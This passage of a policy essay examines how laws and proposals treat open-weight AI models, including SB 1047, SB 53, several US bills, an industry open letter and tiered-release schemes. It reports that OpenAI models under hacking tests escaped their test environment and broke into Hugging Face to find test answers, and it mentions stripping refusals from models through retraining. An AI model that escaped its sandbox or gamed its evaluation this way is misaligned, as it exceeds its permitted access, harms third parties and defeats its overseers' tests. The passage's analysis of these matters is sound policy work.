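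The foundations' influence is clearer here than in the AI Act. Large software companies also wanted lighter rules, but a category that excludes manufacturers would not help them. The definition of a steward fits organisations like Eclipse and the Python Software Foundation, and very few others.

### Whether AI projects could have stewards

A similar category would suit EleutherAI or LAION. Without needing a legal department, such a group could write a policy on dangerous capabilities, name someone to receive reports of misuse, share its test results with companies that use the model, and answer questions from a body like AISI. The absence of fines would also matter to a university that might otherwise not risk publishing.

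The category would leave out most of the models that governments worry about. Moonshot, Mistral, OpenAI and Amazon sell AI services, so they would probably be treated as manufacturers. A lawmaker could extend the lighter duties to them, but a company that spends millions on training could presumably also pay for tests.

Weights also differ from ordinary software in who benefits from a repair. A flaw in a web server endangers whoever runs it, so users have a good reason to install the fix. A model's dangerous abilities mostly threaten other people, so an attacker has no such reason to update. A software steward does most of its work after publication, collecting reports and sending out fixes, but an AI steward would have to do its most important work before release.

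A workable law might combine the steward's light duties with retraining tests for the few models that score highly on cheaper tests. Small projects would mostly have to do paperwork, and a public laboratory could run the retraining tests for a non-profit.

### SB 1047 and copies beyond the developer's control

California's SB 1047 came closer than either European law to making an open developer responsible for what other people do with its weights. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a later version covered only those that also cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to guard against "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

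The first text required a developer to be able to shut a model down completely, including copies and derivative models. It didn't clearly limit this to copies the developer held, and nobody could shut down every copy of a model once its weights were published. The developer also had to consider what the model might do after someone modified it. Open-source developers saw these requirements as effectively a ban on publishing large models.

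Jeremy Howard, who teaches programmers to build AI models, proposed regulating the use of models in products instead of the release of their weights. He argued that the maker of a general-purpose tool can't guarantee what others will do with it. His rule would work for a hospital that installs a faulty diagnostic system, but it would do little about a criminal who runs a model privately.

Wiener changed the bill several times over the next few months. One amendment limited the shutdown duty to models and derivatives under the developer's control, so developers who published weights no longer had to be able to shut down other people's copies. Another shifted responsibility for a fine-tuned model from the original developer to whoever fine-tuned it, if they spent more than $10 million and used a large amount of computing power.

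The second change helped open developers less than it seemed to. Retraining like that in *Deep Ignorance* costs far less than $10 million, and OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss probably did too, so the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care against nearly every realistic attacker. Putting that duty on the original developer makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm, because only they can test the model before it spreads. But it also gave developers a strong reason to keep weights private.

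Wiener presented the shutdown change as a response to open-source developers, which makes it their clearest success in California. Anthropic had more influence than they did on the August 2024 amendments, which dropped a planned state agency and limited when the attorney general could sue before any harm occurred. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face sent Wiener a joint letter that month about the bill's likely effect on open development, so the changes evidently hadn't satisfied them.

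Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objections were that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. He didn't base the veto on open source. OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capital firms and several members of Congress had also opposed the bill, all of whom could probably get the governor's attention more easily than EleutherAI.

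### SB 53

After SB 1047, several states moved from liability towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener based much of his next bill, SB 53, on their report. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

SB 53 applies to models above the same 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law has no shutdown duty and creates no new liability for harm caused by a modified copy.

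It also has no exemption for open weights. Making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deployment, so a covered developer must publish its report whether it opens the weights or sells access. This equal treatment is easier to defend than a blanket exemption, and a developer can comply without controlling copies that others hold. But requiring the same report in both cases is a modest achievement, since a developer could report a serious danger and publish the weights anyway.

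The threshold probably leaves out the open models that most need attention. K3 would need to be trained on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, by the estimate used above for the European threshold. Reflection's Beam would also fall well below the threshold. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 ignored smaller models, yet the law he signed kept that bill's computing threshold.

Open-source groups were only partly responsible for SB 53. They helped make SB 1047 controversial, and the controversy led to a narrower law. But large closed developers also preferred transparency to liability, and the veto of SB 1047 made Wiener start again.

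### The bills in Congress

Federal lawmakers returned to these questions in 2026. An earlier Senate bill counted an open-source release as a deployment and set fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that broke its rules, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, had written to Meta about the LLaMA leak.

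In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran revived SB 1047's original problem by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026)). If that duty covered every copy, no covered developer could lawfully publish weights. If it covered only the developer's own machines, as in California's amended bill, an open developer could comply by switching off its online service, even though everyone else's copies would keep running.

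*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals as of early December, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main rule | Who tests |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent organisations |
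| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or public use | Government evaluators inside companies |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |

MONITOR, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would probably have the largest effect on open weights, because developers would need approval before uploading them. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, but the August 2026 testing framework covers only closed models. A licence that also covered open models would extend it considerably and invite the same First Amendment challenge as a release ban.

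The first version of FRONTIER, H.R. 9925, based its duties more on the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with size, and a sponsor quoted by Capitol Releases said the bill tied coverage to research spending to leave out start-ups. The largest developers would have had to publish a risk plan, protect their weights, register with the government and undergo a yearly audit (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). A separate federal draft from June would have covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

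Such limits protect volunteers without mentioning open source, and they are simpler to apply than a test of whether a licence is open enough. But they would also exempt a small, well-funded company that published a dangerous model before it had much revenue. Spending is a better measure than revenue, because a company has to spend money to train a model but may publish it without earning anything.

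SAFE would go furthest in testing. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), its sponsors, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Their announcement doesn't mention open weights. Evaluators inside a company could find a danger well before the weights were ready to publish, and the Commerce Secretary could then block the release. An emergency order after publication would have the same weakness as a European recall.

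The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. A developer that released a model about every 100 days, as Moonshot did in 2026, could publish five in that time.

SAFE's tests could matter less to open developers than its liability rule, which would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Suppose a customer downloads an American open model and retrains it to work as an agent, and the agent breaks into another company's network by mistake. If the original developer had to pay, publishing a capable model could become too expensive to insure. If liability ended once someone changed the weights, closed developers would carry a risk that open ones avoided, and critics of Europe's exemption would have a similar complaint about the American rule.

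Under SB 1047, a developer's liability for a retrained copy of its model depended on how much the customer had spent on retraining. Congress could instead protect developers from that liability if, before release, they had attacked the model by retraining it, disclosed the results and met the government's standard. OpenAI attacked gpt-oss this way and disclosed the results, though no law required it to.

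## What the Hugging Face intrusion and the open-weights letter show about open developers in policy

Open-source groups argued mostly about costs and legal duties when they pressed for changes to SB 1047 and the European laws. In July 2026, an open-weight model helped a company defend itself, giving these groups an example to point to. About a week later, much of the technology industry told Washington in an open letter that defenders need such models.

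### How Hugging Face investigated a break-in

On 16 July, the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its internal network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes thousands of actions over a weekend. The agent reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign of changes to the public models on the site.

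Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with some of their safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

To work out what the agent had done, Hugging Face's staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent it to leading closed models through the providers' paid services. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Anthropic had restored Fable 5 about two weeks earlier with a stricter classifier, which may partly explain the blocked requests, though Hugging Face did not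 report which safeguard was responsible.

The staff then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. None of the attack data left the company, which mattered because the log referred to working credentials.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. SANS, which trains security staff, similarly argues that a tested model is a better fallback than a procedure for requesting an exception.

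### What one incident can prove

The case shows that safeguards on a hosted model can lock out a legitimate defender during an attack, and that GLM-5.2 was good enough for this job. It doesn't show that open weights help defenders more than attackers overall, or that GLM-5.2 was better than the closed models at reading the log, because the closed models never analyzed it.

A provider can also reduce the problem by approving defenders in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for this, Trusted Access for Cyber, after the break-in. Approval helps only if a company has it before an attack, and the company must still send its logs to somebody else's machines.

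Because GLM-5.2 accepts attack material, it is useful to criminals too. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved building working exploits. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around its limits, but also quoted a security consultant who thought many of the AI-made attacks seen so far weren't very good.

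Hugging Face was also an unusual victim because it had suitable machines and staff who work with models every day. A small hospital would probably have to rent the machines and find someone to set up the model during the attack.

David Sacks cited the intrusion to argue that American models shouldn't have limits on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. His argument supports loosening limits on closed models, but Hugging Face had written that the incident was not a reason to oppose safety measures on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, stressed independence instead: "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." Forlini (2026) points out in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Delangue's business depends on open models and that he had opposed restrictions on them before.

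The case is strongest as evidence against a US ban on American companies using Chinese models. Such a ban would have kept Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 but would not have affected the intruder, an American closed system. The case is weaker evidence against requiring tests before a model's release, because defenders could still use any model that passed.

The intrusion also weakens the assumption that closed models are safe because their developers control them, since OpenAI lost control of its own models during a test. But OpenAI could afterwards deactivate the prototype, encrypt it and cut off its researchers' access, which nobody could have done with published weights.

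### The letter and its signatories

Hugging Face was an early signatory of Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort, according to Fortune (2026). The letter had 25 signatories in an early report (Rigsby, *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models*) and 32 by the end of the first day (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison found 235 on 2 August (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026), and Microsoft put the total at more than 270 the next day.

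The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They argue that a start-up or university can build on an advanced model without training one, that customers can change suppliers, and that competition lowers prices. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They defend distillation as a normal technique, which surprised Willison, but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

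The open-weights letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified copies are hard to trace. But it asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to invest in shared computing power, datasets and evaluation tools.

Most of the signatories have a commercial reason to want open weights.

| Signatories | Examples | What they gain |
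|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | NVIDIA, AMD, Intel | Sales to anyone who runs a model |
| Suppliers of computing power | CoreWeave, Together AI, Fireworks AI | Fees for running models they didn't have to train |
| Developers that publish weights | Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Freedom to publish, and more users |
| Software companies | Notion, Replit, Zoom | Cheaper models and a choice of suppliers |
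| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Y Combinator | Lower costs for the start-ups they fund |
| Foundations and community projects | EleutherAI, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation | Models that anyone can study and build on |

Their interests don't make the claims false, and these companies are well placed to know what open models save them. They are less reliable judges of the danger, because most of them would profit from a risky model as much as from a safe one.

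OpenAI and Google signed the letter after the first group, though both mainly sell access to closed models (Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*). They gave up little by signing, since both publish some weights and the letter places no obligations on closed or open developers. The signatories praise evaluation and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), but they don't promise to do either before they publish weights.

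They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard works reasonably well for a closed service, whose provider can respond to the first serious incident, but not for open weights, which nobody can recall after release.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that declined to sign the letter. In a reply on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with much of it and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good (Anthropic). He also opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate businesses are rarely the ones likely to misuse a model.

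He disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while vaccines and treatments take years even when everything goes well. The Hugging Face case doesn't resolve this concern, because the company closed the hole in its software within days, and no country could protect its population from a new virus that fast.

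Amodei proposed mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but would exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether a model behaves as its developer intends. He wrote that the tests would have to be worldwide to be effective, and he thought China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons.

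Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since cheap open models compete with Claude and an expensive test could slow them. But the same tests would apply to Claude, and the letter contains no good argument against testing. An open model that passed would still lower prices, widen access and help defenders. The signatories argued against prohibition, but the White House's August framework went further and left open models out of even a voluntary review.

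A better objection is that small developers couldn't afford the tests. Dries Buytaert, who founded Drupal, a widely used open-source program for running websites, warns in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy may protect them from competition without making anyone safer. An exemption for weaker models would solve most of this problem for volunteers, but a mid-sized company with one very capable model would still need help paying for the tests.

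### Who speaks for volunteers and researchers

Only about a dozen of the more than 270 signatories appear to be foundations or community projects, and none is a university. Six groups wrote jointly to European lawmakers in 2023. Three of them, EleutherAI, GitHub and Hugging Face, also signed the American letter. Creative Commons, Open Future and LAION did not, though they may not have been asked.

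Companies and volunteers who publish weights both want to avoid a general ban, but they need different things from a law. Meta has lawyers, revenue and products that benefit from its models. A volunteer group or university laboratory usually publishes much weaker models, and needs rules it can follow without a lawyer. It would lose nothing if mandatory tests applied only to models much stronger than its own, but Meta would have to comply. Officials should therefore be sceptical when a large company cites hobbyists as a reason to reject a rule that exempts them.

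Foundations are the obvious representatives for volunteers, though some depend on the same companies for money. The Linux Foundation, for example, gets much of its income from corporate members. EleutherAI is closer to working researchers and can offer evidence from its own work on *Deep Ignorance*. But Özcan and colleagues point out that community projects like EleutherAI's typically have no formal process for deciding whether to release a model, and don't systematically study how people might misuse one. Such a group can tell officials which duties it could manage, but it can't yet give them much assurance about its own releases.

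Businesses that use AI have professional lobbyists, such as the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for software companies. On 2 December 2026 the BSA urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that benefits such as lower costs reach every sector of industry (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). In July it had asked the Senate Commerce Committee for "narrowly tailored safeguards" on frontier models that pose national security risks (BSA (2026)). Even an industry lobby can evidently support open weights and accept rules for the most dangerous models.

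### The 2024 consultation on open weights

People who would never be invited to sign an industry letter can comment in a public consultation. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, held one in early 2024 because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required a report on open weights. It received more than 300 comments from companies, academics, advocacy groups and individuals.

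Supporters of open release described research and small businesses that depended on published weights. Critics warned of misuse, including the fake sexual images that people were already making with open models. Several researchers urged the agency to consider marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond what closed models, search engines and other tools already make possible.

NTIA adopted that comparison in its July 2024 report. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting weights at the time or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to monitor the risks by collecting evidence and comparing it with thresholds for action, and to restrict release only if the evidence justified doing so.

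The commenters' most lasting contribution was probably this way of framing the question, which applies to any model, whoever publishes it. Its weakness, which later became clear with Reflection's Beam, is that officials can approve a long series of small increases in danger.

Monitoring also has to include tests before release to be of much use. The government could not require such tests in 2024 and still could not in early December 2026. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but CAISI now does some of the monitoring NTIA had in mind.

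### What open developers could offer

**Published risk tests** are the simplest contribution. OpenAI attacked its own gpt-oss and published detailed results, which outsiders criticised. But a developer that tests its own model also chooses the tests and the pass mark, and many developers publish no results. Z.ai reported no results on hacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2, according to CAISI, and Meta published no assessment of Llama 4 against its own safety framework, according to Özcan and colleagues.

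Shared evaluations make up for some of this. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, ran it on its own servers and published its findings roughly three weeks after the weights came out. Z.ai had placed the model's programming ability between two recent versions of Claude Opus. CAISI reproduced some of Z.ai's other scores, but on a private programming test it found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than an older version of Opus. Any laboratory with enough computing power could repeat the work without asking Z.ai. For the closed models, CAISI needed versions with some safeguards switched off, which only their developers could supply.

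CAISI's evaluation came too late to influence the release, and it did not test a copy with the refusals removed. The results therefore show how easily someone can misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts alone, and an attacker could do more than that. An open developer could fix both problems by giving CAISI the weights a month or two before release, along with a version that doesn't refuse.

Staged release allows time for such tests. Moonshot's eleven-day gap did this for Kimi K3, but Moonshot had no duty to change its plans if the testers found something alarming. A developer could go further by promising in advance to delay publication if a test gave a specified result.

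Open-source projects already handle **vulnerability reporting** well. When somebody privately reports a security flaw in Drupal, its security team keeps the flaw secret while programmers prepare a fix, then publishes the fix with a warning to website owners. A developer of open weights could likewise take private reports of ways around a model's safeguards and warn the companies that run the model so they can add filters. The warning wouldn't stop someone who wants the unsafe behaviour, and publishing the details too early would make that behaviour easier for them to get.

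**Host rules** can make models safer to download. Özcan and colleagues describe Guardian, a scanning tool connected to Hugging Face that has helped find security flaws in thousands of open models. Scanning also protects the host, since the July intruder got in through a malicious dataset. But a scanner like Guardian checks for hidden code and tampering, and can't detect whether an intact model would help its user attack someone else. Hugging Face's record with deepfake models also shows that a written rule achieves little when the host doesn't enforce it.

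**Help with drafting thresholds** may be the most valuable offer, because open developers know what training and retraining cost, and how ordinary users modify models. The two levels of duty in the EU's AI Act resemble what open-source groups had requested. Developers may recommend a threshold just above their own next model, but regulators can guard against this by asking for the data behind a recommendation and by consulting people who don't publish models. In return for the help, regulators could offer a safe harbour, which protects people from legal liability if they meet set conditions. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposed one for open weights in October 2026. The conditions could include several of the measures above.

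### Tiered release

*Beyond the Binary*, the 2025 report by Özcan and colleagues, combines several of these measures in one system that would let developers release a model more widely the safer it proves to be. Public bodies such as AISI would set the thresholds and testing methods. Developers would present a safety case, a structured argument that links precise claims about a model to supporting evidence.

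Most models would pass and remain free for anyone to download. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, and they would have to protect it from theft. Other people could experiment with it in a sandbox on the operator's machines, without receiving the weights. A model too dangerous for any of these arrangements would stay private.

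The proposal's idea of verified access comes from medical research. UK Biobank, for example, shares health data only with approved researchers who agree to security conditions. This approach is riskier for model weights, because a single leak can make the model permanently available to everyone, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. A sandbox avoids that danger, but it doesn't suit research that requires direct access to the weights.

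Running these tiers also takes money and staff, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge. A volunteer project couldn't check thousands of applicants, so a university or public laboratory would have to do it. The report also leaves the thresholds for others to set. Without thresholds, two developers could put equally dangerous models in different tiers, which is close to what happens now.

Buytaert, by contrast, would allow publication by default and give each party duties that match what it controls. Developers would be responsible for testing, hosts for checking origin and file integrity, and companies that build products for permissions. He compares this with road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars that serve alcohol have separate duties.

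He would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger rather than move access to another country. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected that one eventually would. As long as Chinese laboratories publish the strongest open-weight models, few American releases could meet the second.

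The two approaches differ most when a test is inconclusive. Özcan and colleagues would keep the model out of the open tier, and Buytaert would let the developer publish it. An American court that treated weights as speech would probably favor Buytaert's approach, because it would expect the government to prove the danger.

Tiers could also preserve some of what Hugging Face gained from GLM-5.2. If a future model were too dangerous for open release, security teams could apply for verified access alongside researchers. They would have to apply before an attack, as with OpenAI's programme. But once they were running the weights on their own machines, no provider's filter could block their work, and their data would stay in-house.
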